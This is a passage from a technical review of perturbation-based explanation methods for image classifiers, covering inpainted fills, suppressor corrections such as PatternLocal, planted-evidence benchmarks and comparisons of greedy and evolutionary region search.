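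Another of their experiments isolated the effect of the fill more directly by moving a 53 × 53 patch across 1,000 photographs and recording how much the class probability changed when the patch lay outside the object's box. The average change was 0.09 with a grey patch and 0.04 with generated content. The classifier and photographs were the same, so more than half of the background's apparent effect depended on the fill. The remaining 0.04 could reflect real use of the background or changes that the inpainter introduced.

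LIME-G's maps also varied less between repeat runs than LIME's, especially with 150 regions instead of 50, but LIME was more stable on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects. Agarwal and Nguyen did not count how many of LIME's highlighted background regions were no longer highlighted when they changed the fill.

Lindl and colleagues updated the method in 2026 with LaMa, a newer inpainter. Their version, LILI, also widens the mask, because superpixels often leave thin edges of an object uncovered, and a realistic inpainter can use them to redraw the object. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa rebuilt the hidden fruit from these edges. Widening the mask by eight pixels covered them, so LaMa drew background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

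They compared realism using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the network features of masked images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. LILI scored 6.7, standard LIME 30.5 and their reimplementation of LIME-G 56.5. By this measure, LIME-G's older generated fills were less realistic than standard LIME's flat colours. But an inpainter that rebuilds the hidden object also scores well, so a low distance does not prove that the fill has removed the evidence.

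Lindl and colleagues also report that LILI's explanations scored better than those of LIME or LIME-G on 100 photographs. They used the saliency metric, which crops the image to the highlighted area and gives better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognises. The metric does not measure how many background highlights came from the fill. The classifier was Inception-v3, an older convolutional network, so the results may not apply to transformers.

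### LIME+ and its user study

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, keep the usual fill and instead reduce the influence of masked images that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. In LIME+, an additional network measures the similarity *h* between an image and its nearest class. The masked image then receives a weight between 0 and 1:

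$$s = \frac{h(\text{masked}) - h(\text{all grey})}{h(\text{original}) - h(\text{all grey})}.$$

LIME+ multiplies the class probability by *s* before fitting the surrogate. This corrects probabilities that are too high on unnatural images. It cannot correct the freight car's probability of 0.003, which was too low, because multiplying it by a number below 1 lowers it further. The additional network may also favour regions that look like an object, whether or not the classifier uses them.

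In the user study, 39 people compared LIME with LIME+ on ten photographs and answered ten questions about which explanation was better. They preferred LIME+ for quality, satisfaction, curiosity, trust and understanding, with effect sizes of 0.45 to 0.67 standard deviations. Qiu and colleagues chose the photographs from those where the two maps visibly differed, so the study does not show how often LIME+ helps. They calculated no accuracy measures for LIME.

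Their occlusion results show why preferences are weak evidence. Participants strongly preferred the modified version, with effect sizes of 1.15 to 2.01. But in a separate test with ResNet-50 on the PASCAL VOC photographs, a weighted measure of how much of the highlight lay inside the object's box fell from 0.702 to 0.622 with the modification. On ImageNet, the measure barely changed.

### The bias of generated fills

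One objection to generated fills is that they replace a visible artefact with a less visible one. Agarwal and Nguyen found that their inpainter worked well when it replaced a bird with background, but added feathers and beaks when it had to draw the background around a bird. LIME's half-hidden pictures often require both at once. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) repaints parts of a photograph to look like the classifier's second choice, but repaints at most half of the photograph, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object.

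Replacing a lesion with healthy tissue is a natural choice for medical scans. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites studies that do this, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a generated healthy scan as the starting point for integrated gradients. Such a generator can also alter healthy areas, as in the counterfactual maps from CAE, and these changes may affect the score.

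Averaging over many plausible fills reduces the influence of any single one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an established version of this idea, prediction difference analysis, which in effect calculates

$$a_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \mid x'_{\text{outside } j} = x_{\text{outside } j}\big],$$

where *x′* keeps everything outside region *j* and varies its contents. This requires a model of what could plausibly appear there, so the result still depends on that model.

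A realistic fill measures only what a region adds beyond what could be predicted from its surroundings, so even a perfect inpainter can hide a real dependence. In the photographs of wolves in snow, an inpainter would replace a patch of snow with more snow. The classifier's score would hardly change, and the snow would drop out of the explanation even though the classifier relied on it.

### Reading the result of a changed fill

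The most informative experiment changes the fill while keeping the classifier, regions and masks the same. If a background highlight disappears, its rank depended on the fill, unless sampling error removed it. Repeat runs with the original fill show whether sampling error alone could have done so. A highlight that remains under several very different fills probably has another cause, such as a decoy effect or a classifier that really uses the background.

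When a highlight disappears under a new fill, the old fill may have added a pattern or the new one may have failed to hide the content. Comparing fills with different weaknesses helps to show which happened. If the snow behind a wolf matters when replaced with grey, noise or a generated forest, but not when replaced with generated snow, the classifier probably uses the snow. If a region matters only when replaced with grey, the grey patch is more likely the cause.

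The same experiment would help explain the retinal scan that Xie and colleagues presented as a trap. They could fill the off-tissue region with dark background from elsewhere in the same scan, or with several such samples. If the class probability no longer fell, the original fill had probably caused the drop, unless the classifier relied only on the area being dark. If it still fell, the classifier would probably be using something specific to that region, such as a faint mark or scanner noise.

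## Experiments where the true evidence is planted

A background highlight that remains when the fill changes may still be correct, because the classifier may use the background. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by making images in which only chosen pixels depend on the class. A highlight on any other pixels then cannot mark evidence of the class, and nobody has to outline objects by hand.

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) write in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* that hand-drawn outlines are a particular problem in medicine. An expert may overlook a feature that a network has found, or outline something that only seemed related to the disease in earlier, small studies. Medical opinion also changes. For example, researchers are now questioning whether protein plaques in the brain cause dementia in the way they had assumed.

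*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and has a network name the shape. The scenes do not predict the shape, so the paper counts any attribution to them as an error. In a photograph of a bird, by contrast, a network might reasonably use the branches. The paper uses the Waldo images to test heatmaps built from a network's internal activations, not masking methods.

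### Why a good classifier uses uninformative pixels

A background pixel can be useful to a classifier even if it contains no information about the class. In the suppressor example from the start of the report, *x*₁ = *s* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*, where *s* is the signal and *n* is noise, so the model *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers *s* exactly.

Suppose that *s* = 1 and *n* = −2 in one image, so *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₂ = −2. For a linear model with a fill of zero and unlimited masks, LIME's coefficient for each measurement is the model's weight times the measurement's value, which gives −1 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂. LIME usually displays only positive coefficients, so it would highlight only *x*₂, which contains no signal.

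The suppressor can also have the larger weight in the model itself. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed two classes and two measurements with correlated noise. Only the first measurement differs between the classes. If its noise has standard deviation σ₁, the other's has σ₂ and their correlation is *c*, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

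$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in the first measurement, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times the informative measurement's. The ratio has no upper limit. Wilming and colleagues showed that most of the attribution methods they studied assign importance to the suppressor in this setting.

An established correction for linear models multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the first example, with independent signal and noise, this gives

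$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2 \\ \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each number on the right is the covariance between a measurement and the model's output, *s*. Because *s* varies with *x*₁ and is unrelated to *x*₂, all the attribution goes to *x*₁.

This removes statistical false positives, meaning features with no connection to the class. But *x*₂ was never a false positive with respect to the model, because the model uses it. If the sensor for *x*₂ failed and returned zero, the model's output would change from *s* to *s* + *n*. Someone responsible for the model needs to know about this dependence, which the corrected explanation omits.

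The correction can even create a false positive by crediting a measurement the model doesn't use. If a third measurement, *x*₃, also contains the signal but the model gives it a weight of zero, its covariance with the output is still σ_s², so it gets as much credit as *x*₁. In a brain scan, *x*₃ could be the swelling around a tumour, which counterfactual maps can wrongly highlight in the same way.

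*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues for the statistical sense because people who use explanations to look for a cause of disease, or for a confounder such as a hospital's scanner mark, first need to know which features are connected with the class. A method that also highlights suppressors cannot provide this information. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that earlier definitions of a suppressor partly contradict each other, and its own definition includes features that carry some information about the class.

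### How PatternLocal corrects a surrogate

A classifier of images is rarely linear, so it has no single set of weights to correct. Gjølbye and colleagues apply the covariance correction to a local surrogate instead. Their method, PatternLocal, works like this:

1. LIME or a similar method fits a linear surrogate near the image and gives each region a weight.
2. PatternLocal divides the training images into the same regions and describes each region by a number.
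3. It applies the surrogate's weights to every training image, which gives each one a response *ỹ*.
4. It gives more weight to training images that resemble the image to be explained.
5. It scores each region by how closely its value *x_j* varies with the response:

$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}.$$

The penalty λ keeps the scores stable when few training images are similar to the one being explained. PatternLocal uses the surrogate's response rather than the true class label, because scores computed from the label would explain the task instead of the model.

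Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with a non-linear example. They observe *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, and the class depends on whether *s*₁ and *s*₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃), which equals *s*₁*s*₂. At any point, the slopes of this function satisfy *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 0, and *w*₃ is usually not zero, so a local linear explanation credits the suppressor *x*₃. Its covariance with the response is

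$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_3, \tilde y) = \sigma_d^2\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = 0,$$

so PatternLocal gives it no credit.

This proof uses the covariance of the whole dataset, but PatternLocal gives more weight to similar images, which matters when the neighbourhood is small. In the linear example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, if the signal and noise are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and the similarity weight is a bell curve of width *h*, the size of the suppressor's credit is 1/(1 + *h*²) of that of *x*₁. This is a tenth when *h* = 3 and a half when *h* = 1, and the correction disappears as *h* approaches 0. The proof also uses slopes as weights, whereas LIME's image coefficients measure the effect of showing or hiding a region. The proof therefore does not directly apply to them, and the evidence for combining LIME with PatternLocal has to come from experiments.

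### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduces a set of benchmarks to test for this kind of false positive. Each consists of 40,000 grey 64 × 64-pixel images that contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks. In the simplest version, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In another, the shapes vary in position and rotation. In the XOR version, both shapes appear in every image, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match, so neither shape reveals the class on its own.

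Whether the images contain suppressors depends on the background. In white noise, every pixel varies independently, so a pixel outside the shape cannot help a classifier remove the noise from a pixel inside it. Clark and colleagues also made a version with smoothed noise, in which nearby pixels have similar values. A classifier can then use the pixels around the shape as suppressors, by estimating the noise inside the shape from them and subtracting it.

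Of the 16 attribution methods tested, including LIME, most performed worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that did not use the classifier outperformed nearly all of them on moving shapes and on the XOR task. Edge detectors have an advantage here because the shapes have sharp outlines, and the moving shapes also had to stand out strongly for the networks to learn them. In the example images, LIME often failed to produce a sensible map for any of the three types of network.

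On the simple, moving and XOR versions, Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with LIME, five methods based on gradients or backward passes through the network, and two edge detectors. In the main test, every pixel was its own region. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on the XOR and moving versions, except that the edge detectors were as good or better for moving shapes on smoothed noise. LIME performed worse with superpixels than with single pixels on these images.

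Another experiment by Gjølbye and colleagues isolates the effect of suppressors. They kept the signal strength fixed on small XOR images and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. As the share of smoothed noise increased, the error of every method except PatternLocal rose, and LIME fell further behind. This is good evidence that correlated backgrounds cause some of LIME's false positives.

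However, PatternLocal's maps were also better than LIME's on white noise, where there are no suppressors to remove. In the paper's example images, the improvement was largest there. Part of PatternLocal's advantage must therefore have another source, probably the training images, which can smooth out errors in LIME's weights and favour pixels that vary with the class.

The comparison also gave PatternLocal four settings to tune, while LIME had one. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by minimising the distance between its maps and the true shapes on a separate set of images. Outside planted experiments, the true shapes are unknown, so the settings can't be tuned this way.

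Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on XAI-TRIS images of 8 × 8 pixels. Three of the five brought the average precision of 16 explanation methods almost back to its level on white noise, though the improvement varied widely between methods. The network has to learn from the transformed images, so this approach can't be used to explain a classifier already in use. It also doesn't always remove suppressors completely. In the linear example with equal variances, a transformation called sphering leaves *x*₂ with half the weight of *x*₁.

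### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Oliveira and colleagues planted evidence in more realistic images. They took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions in a slice were either all compact or all irregular, and the network had to tell which. They measured compactness as 4π*A*/*p*², where *A* is a lesion's area and *p* its perimeter. This equals 1 for a circle. Compact lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. Suppressors may occur here as well, since the surrounding tissue can help a network estimate how bright the scan would have been without the lesion.

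Gjølbye and colleagues tested LIME, which Oliveira and colleagues did not, on a test set of 2,500 slices reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. The network was more than 90% accurate. LIME and PatternLocal both used superpixels. One error measure is the share of a map's total weight that lies outside the lesions. The other is the average distance the weight would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Gjølbye and colleagues calculated both measures for the complete maps and for only the parts with a normalised importance above 0.9.

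| Method | Weight outside lesions, complete map | Weight outside lesions, above 0.9 | Distance, complete map | Distance, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 97.1% | 97.6% | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| PatternLocal | 96.9% | 82.7% | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| Integrated gradients | 89.4% | 53.8% | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Sobel edge detector | 95.0% | 100.0% | 0.137 | 0.276 |

On the complete maps, the correction made almost no difference, and both LIME and PatternLocal did worse than every other method, including the edge detectors. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The correction helped only in the most important regions, where the average distance fell from about 35 pixels to 18 and PatternLocal selected an average of 2.5 regions per slice, compared with 4.5 for LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that this test is more realistic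 because users look mainly at the strongest regions. They report only one cutoff, so it is unclear how much the advantage depends on that choice.

Even with the correction, 83% of the weight in the selected regions lay outside the lesions. Some of this is unavoidable with superpixels, because a region that contains a small lesion also contains healthy tissue. Integrated gradients, which scores single pixels, had less weight outside the lesions, but its results varied widely (standard deviation 43 percentage points). Neither measure separates healthy tissue from the black border, so the results do not show how often LIME highlighted an off-tissue region.

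PatternLocal needs training images that resemble the scan being explained and are aligned with it. If region 12 covers the left temple in one scan and the eye socket in another, the covariance between its value and the surrogate's response is largely uninformative. Brain scans usually follow a standard view, unlike everyday photographs. A hospital that buys a finished classifier may also lack access to its training data.

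### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) removes a part by rendering the scene again without it, so there is no need to choose a fill. The benchmark contains 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A 3D program renders the birds from different angles, with unrelated objects scattered in the background. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

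Hesse and colleagues tested whether the networks ignored the background by removing background objects one at a time and measuring the class's logit. For the three standard networks they used to test LIME, the logit fell by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases. On images without any bird parts, the networks identified the species no better than chance.

They then tested whether attribution methods marked unimportant parts as important. A bird part or background object counted as unimportant if removing it lowered the logit by less than 5%. The table shows the average share of unimportant parts and objects that each method marked as important.

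| Network | LIME | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 37% | 19% |
| Vision transformer | 15% | 17% | 10% |

LIME also found most of the evidence. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the bird parts that it had marked, the prediction stayed the same for 88% to 96% of the images, depending on the network. When they removed those parts instead, the prediction changed for 90% to 96%. LIME's average score in the overall ranking is much lower, about 0.3 out of 1, because it got zero in two of the three categories. Those two require a score for each part, and Hesse and colleagues used only a yes-or-no map of LIME's highlights.

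The percentages in the table combine background objects with unimportant parts of the bird, so they don't measure highlighted background alone. They may also include parts that LIME was right to mark. Three of a bird's five parts are often enough to tell it from the other 49 species, so removing a single part may hardly change the logit even if the network uses it. The benchmark then classes that part as unimportant, just as occlusion assigns no importance to either of two redundant regions. On the other hand, Hesse and colleagues chose the cutoff for "important" that best balanced missed parts against false positives, which favours every method.

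Later comparisons of search methods use the same birds, and Danese and colleagues built synthetic scenes to test WaFR, their hierarchical search.

### Watermarks and conspicuous features

An experiment with watermarks suggests that some highlights have little to do with what a network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to identify the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the photographs in each class. In the third, the training photographs had no watermark.

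The networks from the first condition relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two classes, was 0.92 on similar photographs and fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. If attributions reflected this reliance, they should have given the watermark much more weight for these networks than for the others.

Clark and colleagues tested five methods based on gradients or backward passes, and all five highlighted the watermark for every network, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of the watermark in a photograph explained more than 45% of the variation in how much weight the maps gave the watermarked area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which suggests that the methods respond to conspicuous features.

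The highlights may have been correct about the model, because the watermark had some effect on its output. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had a watermark. The study did not test masking methods, which measure the output directly. LIME could have a similar tendency with a mean-colour fill, because painting over a sharp watermark changes many more pixels than painting over a clear sky. In a medical scan, this tendency would favour printed labels and the edge of the skull over uniform tissue.

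### When the network ignores the plan

Planting evidence determines what a network could learn, but high accuracy shows only that the network found some solution. Clark, Wilming and Haufe acknowledge that a network may use only part of a tetromino, and that an explanation showing only this part would be equally correct. They therefore include a measure that ignores missed pixels and counts only the share of the explanation's weight that falls outside the shapes.

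The correct answer can also include places that look empty. In the simplest XAI-TRIS task, a missing T at the top left is as informative as an L at the bottom right, so the benchmark counts both locations as correct in every image. Someone who outlined only the visible shape would wrongly call a highlight on the empty location a false positive. The same mistake could happen with a scan that a classifier labels healthy because a particular area contains no lesion.

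One solution is to replace the trained network with a formula. *ShapBPT* (2026) does this with a model whose score is the share of the object's pixels that are visible:

$$f(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|},$$

where *S* is the visible area and *G* is the object. With this model, weight on the background cannot reflect anything the model has learned. LIME would also have little room for error, because the score is exactly linear in the regions. Apart from the small effect of its penalty, each coefficient would equal the region's share of the object, and a region outside the object would get zero. Any highlighted background would then come from regions that straddle the object's edge.

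The formula has no interactions, so it cannot produce a local trap. To test for traps in this way, researchers would have to plant a rule with interactions, such as the boat classifier that also responds to open water, and run occlusion, LIME and greedy search on the same images. The XOR task comes closer to such a test because it requires both shapes, but Gjølbye and colleagues did not test occlusion or greedy search on it.

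Artificial lesions are also simpler than real ones. Real tumours can blend into the surrounding tissue, press on it and make it swell, so the evidence has no exact border for a benchmark to use. Oliveira and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction between compact and irregular lesions has no direct medical basis. They chose it because the more natural task, telling healthy brains from damaged ones, has no obvious correct explanation for a healthy scan.

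The results also depend on which images a network trained on first. Oliveira and colleagues compared networks first trained on other MRI scans with networks first trained on everyday photographs. At similar accuracy, the networks first trained on MRI scans produced more precise maps with every method tested. Even for highly accurate networks, the maps for individual slices ranged from very good to very poor, so a method's average score on planted lesions is weak evidence that its map of a particular patient's scan is correct.

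## Comparisons of greedy, random and wider search

If a method highlights background because its search stopped at a poor set of regions, a wider search with the same classifier, candidate regions and fill should find a better set and highlight less background. Recent studies come close to testing this, but most report only whether the wider search reached a better score. Background can raise the score too, so a better score doesn't show that the search highlighted less of it.

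### Greedy search against random masks

LIMA, the greedy method from *Less is More*, ranks every region in the image:

1. It adds each unranked region in turn to the regions it has already ranked.
2. It runs the classifier twice on each resulting set, once with only that set visible and once with only that set hidden.
3. It ranks next the region whose set does best on both counts, meaning that the class score is high when the set is visible and low when it is hidden.
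4. It repeats these steps until it has ranked every region.

This takes 2,550 runs of the classifier for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100.

Gu and colleagues compared this search with two methods that use random masks, RISE and HSIC. HSIC, the method from *Making Sense of Dependence*, measures how strongly the class score depends on which parts of the image are visible. For each network, they used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, cut each into about 50 regions, and converted every method's map into a ranking of those same regions. The table also includes PhaseWin, their faster approximation of greedy search.

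| Method | Classifier runs | Insertion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Deletion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | about 1,740 | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.793 | 0.145 |
| PhaseWin | about 900 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.223 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.608 | 0.243 |

Greedy search clearly outperformed RISE with about a third as many runs. This fits poorly with the idea that choosing one region at a time usually leads far from the evidence. But the tests favour greedy search because it chooses each region partly to raise the score that the insertion test measures. RISE estimates average effects over random masks and doesn't check how well its top regions work together. Gu and colleagues did not test LIME.

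### PhaseWin and the share of weight on the object

PhaseWin saves runs by not measuring every region again at every step. It works in phases:

1. It measures how much each remaining region would add to the score and accepts the best one.
2. It compares the other regions with that gain. Regions with a similar gain stay in the current phase, regions with almost none drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase.
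3. It sorts the regions in the current phase by the gains it has already measured, and measures only those near the top again.
4. It accepts or postpones each of these, and ends the phase when a new measurement falls too far below the last accepted gain.

The gains measured in the first step become inaccurate when regions interact. In the boat example, one half of the boat adds nothing until the other half is visible, so a search that scored only visible regions could drop that half too early. Gu and colleagues set the threshold for dropping regions very low, so this rarely happens.

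If short-sighted choices cause background highlights, as the trap diagnosis holds, PhaseWin should put more weight on the background than greedy search does, because it checks fewer options. Gu and colleagues measured the share of attribution inside the object's box for Grounding DINO, an object detector, on three sets of annotated photographs. The table shows their results with 50 regions. ODAM uses the detector's gradients and does not search.

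| Method | COCO: insertion | COCO: share inside | RefCOCO: insertion | RefCOCO: share inside | LVIS: insertion | LVIS: share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.520 | 20.5% | 0.728 | 37.4% | 0.341 | 14.4% |
| PhaseWin | 0.479 | 18.4% | 0.701 | 35.3% | 0.307 | 13.7% |
| RISE | 0.441 | 18.5% | 0.618 | 28.7% | 0.281 | 14.6% |
| ODAM | 0.310 | 20.3% | 0.478 | 35.3% | 0.201 | 20.5% |

Greedy search put more weight inside the box than PhaseWin on all three collections. With 50 regions the difference was 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, and with 100 regions it was 4.2 to 6.1. This supports the diagnosis, because the detector, regions and fill were the same and only the search differed.

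Across all four methods, though, insertion, which measures how well a method recovers the detector's score, is a poor guide to how much of the method's weight falls on the object. ODAM had by far the lowest insertion scores, but the share of its weight inside the box matched greedy search's on COCO and was higher on LVIS.

Greedy search put its highest point on the object in 98% of cases on COCO, 96% on RefCOCO and 99% on LVIS. The highest point probably marks the first region it chose, in which case greedy search rarely started in the background. The result may not apply to image classifiers, because the detector also had to locate the object, and that requirement probably favours regions on the object.

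### Scattered fragments of background

Over 27,000 comparisons on ImageNet photographs, Gu and colleagues found that greedy search's insertion score was on average 4.1 points higher than PhaseWin's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The lead exceeded ten points in only 13.1% of the comparisons, but these contributed 53.7% of greedy search's total lead in the comparisons it won.

They then looked at the three photographs with the largest gaps. According to their analysis, the networks responded to small, noisy fragments, often in the background, which the segmentation had scattered over several regions. Greedy search found these fragments because it remeasured every remaining region at each step, while PhaseWin selected them later or missed them. Greedy search therefore got its higher score on these photographs by selecting background, and it would probably have more false positives than PhaseWin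 if the selected regions were compared with an outline of the object.

Revealing the fragments raised the class score, but they may make no difference in the complete photograph. Their effect could also be due only to the fill, which Gu and colleagues did not vary in these examples.

When Gu and colleagues cut the same photographs into fewer, larger regions, the fragments merged and PhaseWin performed nearly as well as greedy search. They conclude that the original regions suited the network poorly and that greedy search has no general advantage. The three photographs show that improving the score and reducing background highlights can conflict. Because they were chosen for their extreme gaps, they cannot show how often thorough search selects background.

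### Starting from a better set

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* agrees with part of the local-trap explanation. It argues that greedy search often misses the best overall set because it takes the best region at each step. It proposes searching for a good starting set, then using greedy search to rank the remaining regions, and tests two ways of doing this on photographs cut into 64 regions.

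One of them, CoPAIR, groups the regions into 16 blocks and scores each block on its own. It then tests pairs of the most promising blocks, which directly addresses cases like the boat classifier.

The other, TRACE, samples sets of a fixed size:

1. It draws 32 random sets of eight regions and scores each one with everything else hidden.
2. It keeps the seven best sets and makes the regions that appear in them more likely in the next draw.
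3. After five rounds, it takes the best set it has seen and puts its regions in greedy order.
4. It keeps just enough of these regions to reach 80% of the set's score and returns the others to the pool.

There are about 4.4 billion sets of eight regions, and TRACE tries at most 160. This can work only if good sets are fairly common. The paper assumes, without measuring it, that 1% of all sets reach at least 80% of the best possible score, and calculates that 160 purely random draws would then include at least one such set 80% of the time.

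On correctly classified photographs, starting greedy search from TRACE's set raised the insertion score by 0.7 to 2.5 points, depending on the network. CoPAIR raised it by 3.6 points for one network and lowered it by 0.1 for another. Deletion scores got worse on both networks in the paper's second comparison, rising with TRACE from 0.046 to 0.072 for CLIP RN101 and from 0.130 to 0.142 for ResNet-101.

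This is probably because the starting sets changed the goal as well as the search. Greedy search must try 2,080 sets to rank 64 regions. Here it took about 4,080 runs, roughly two per set, so it apparently scored each set once with its regions visible and once with them hidden. TRACE scored its sets only with their regions visible, which favours insertion. A greedy search that did the same might have gained as much without a better starting point.

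Even if the gains of a few points are real, they suggest that greedy search already came close to the best sets these methods could find. It is also unclear from the scores whether the new sets contained less background.

### Evolving small sets that keep the prediction

Chowdhury and Dubey (2026), in *MOXIE*, compare a wider search directly with LIME. MOXIE is an evolutionary algorithm that looks for sets of regions that preserve the prediction while showing as little of the image as possible:

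1. It cuts the image into about 100 regions and creates 50 random candidate sets. Everything outside a set turns black.
2. For each candidate, it records how far the class probability moves from its original value, and what percentage of the regions the set contains. Lower is better for both.
3. It prefers candidates that no other candidate beats, meaning that none is at least as good on both measures and better on one.
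4. It combines and randomly alters candidates to produce the next generation.
5. After 50 generations, it returns all the unbeaten sets. Together they form a Pareto front, which ranges from very small sets to larger ones that preserve the prediction better.

This takes 2,500 runs of the classifier. Chowdhury and Dubey gave LIME the same number of classifier runs, regions and black fill, and took its top five regions as the explanation. They tested 50 microscope images of blood cells from BloodMNIST and 50 photographs of skin lesions from HAM10000, with four segmentation algorithms and ten runs per image.

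They compared the methods by hypervolume. For a single set that changes the probability by *d* and contains a share *s* of the regions, the hypervolume is

$$(1 - d)(1 - s).$$

A set's score is the area of a rectangle. A set of five regions out of 100 would score 0.95 if it preserved the prediction perfectly and 0.0095 if it changed the probability by 0.99. The hypervolume of a front is the total area that the rectangles of all its sets cover.

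| Dataset | MOXIE, hypervolume | LIME, hypervolume | LIME sets that MOXIE beat on both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.512–0.675 | 0.107–0.122 | 27–39% |
| Skin lesions | 0.923–0.939 | 0.746–0.787 | 94–97% |

The ranges cover the four segmentation algorithms. In the last column, "beat" includes cases with a tie on one of the two measures. MOXIE had the higher hypervolume on every image.

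Much of this lead comes from the way Chowdhury and Dubey set up the comparison. MOXIE, unlike LIME, directly optimises the two quantities that make up the hypervolume. MOXIE is also scored on a whole front of sets, while LIME is scored on only one, and each extra set can increase the area but never reduce it. Treating LIME's ranking as a series of sets (its top region, its top two, and so on) would be fairer, and scoring the whole series would take only about 100 more runs. The comparison also omits greedy insertion, which would need 490 runs to choose five regions out of 100.

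The last column of the table is a better test because it shows whether MOXIE found a set that was no larger than LIME's and preserved the prediction at least as well. For most blood-cell images, MOXIE found no such set. Five regions may be too few for this classifier. MOXIE may also search small sets poorly, since its random starting candidates contain about 30% of the regions.

Chowdhury and Dubey illustrate LIME's weakness with one image from each dataset. When the classifier saw only LIME's top five regions, its confidence fell from 0.99 to almost zero for a skin cancer and from 1.00 to zero for a blood cell. MOXIE's own results for the skin cancer suggest that the limit of five regions was a larger problem than LIME's choice of them:

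| Share of regions visible | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% (LIME) | almost 0 |
| 15% (MOXIE) | 0.02 |
| 22% (MOXIE) | 0.20 |
| 36% (MOXIE) | 0.69 |

Even when a search designed for this purpose chose three times as many regions, they preserved hardly any of the confidence. LIME also fits its surrogate mostly to pictures with about half their regions visible, so its coefficients do not predict what happens when only five regions remain.

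MOXIE's 15% set for this image mainly covered the centre of the lesion, while the larger sets, which had higher confidence, added surrounding skin and parts of the image border. Chowdhury and Dubey conclude that the classifier's confidence depends on areas beyond the lesion. That may be true, but the black fill could also explain the result. Each additional region makes the picture less black and more like the training images, so almost any region might have raised the confidence. Replacing the border regions with an equal area of skin from elsewhere in the picture would help distinguish the two explanations.

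The other skin images show a more serious problem. The classifier labelled 38 of the 50 as melanocytic naevi (common moles) and stayed almost fully confident when only about 1% of the image was visible. It seems to classify even a nearly black picture as a mole, so a search for the smallest sufficient set could return a single patch of bare skin or border with a nearly perfect score.

Without these 38 images, MOXIE's set still beat LIME's in 80% to 90% of cases. This is the study's best evidence that LIME misses better small sets, although it comes from only 12 images. Chowdhury and Dubey do not compare either method's sets with outlines of the lesions, so it is unclear whether MOXIE's better sets contained less background.

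### Growing one connected region

Halmazňa takes another approach in his bachelor's thesis. His software, CIAO, looks for a single connected region whose removal lowers the class score most:

1. CIAO cuts the image into small segments and hides each one on its own.
2. It starts from a segment whose removal lowers the score strongly.
3. It adds neighbouring segments until the region reaches a chosen size.

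It measures the score as log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the probability *p*. This makes small changes visible when the classifier is nearly certain.

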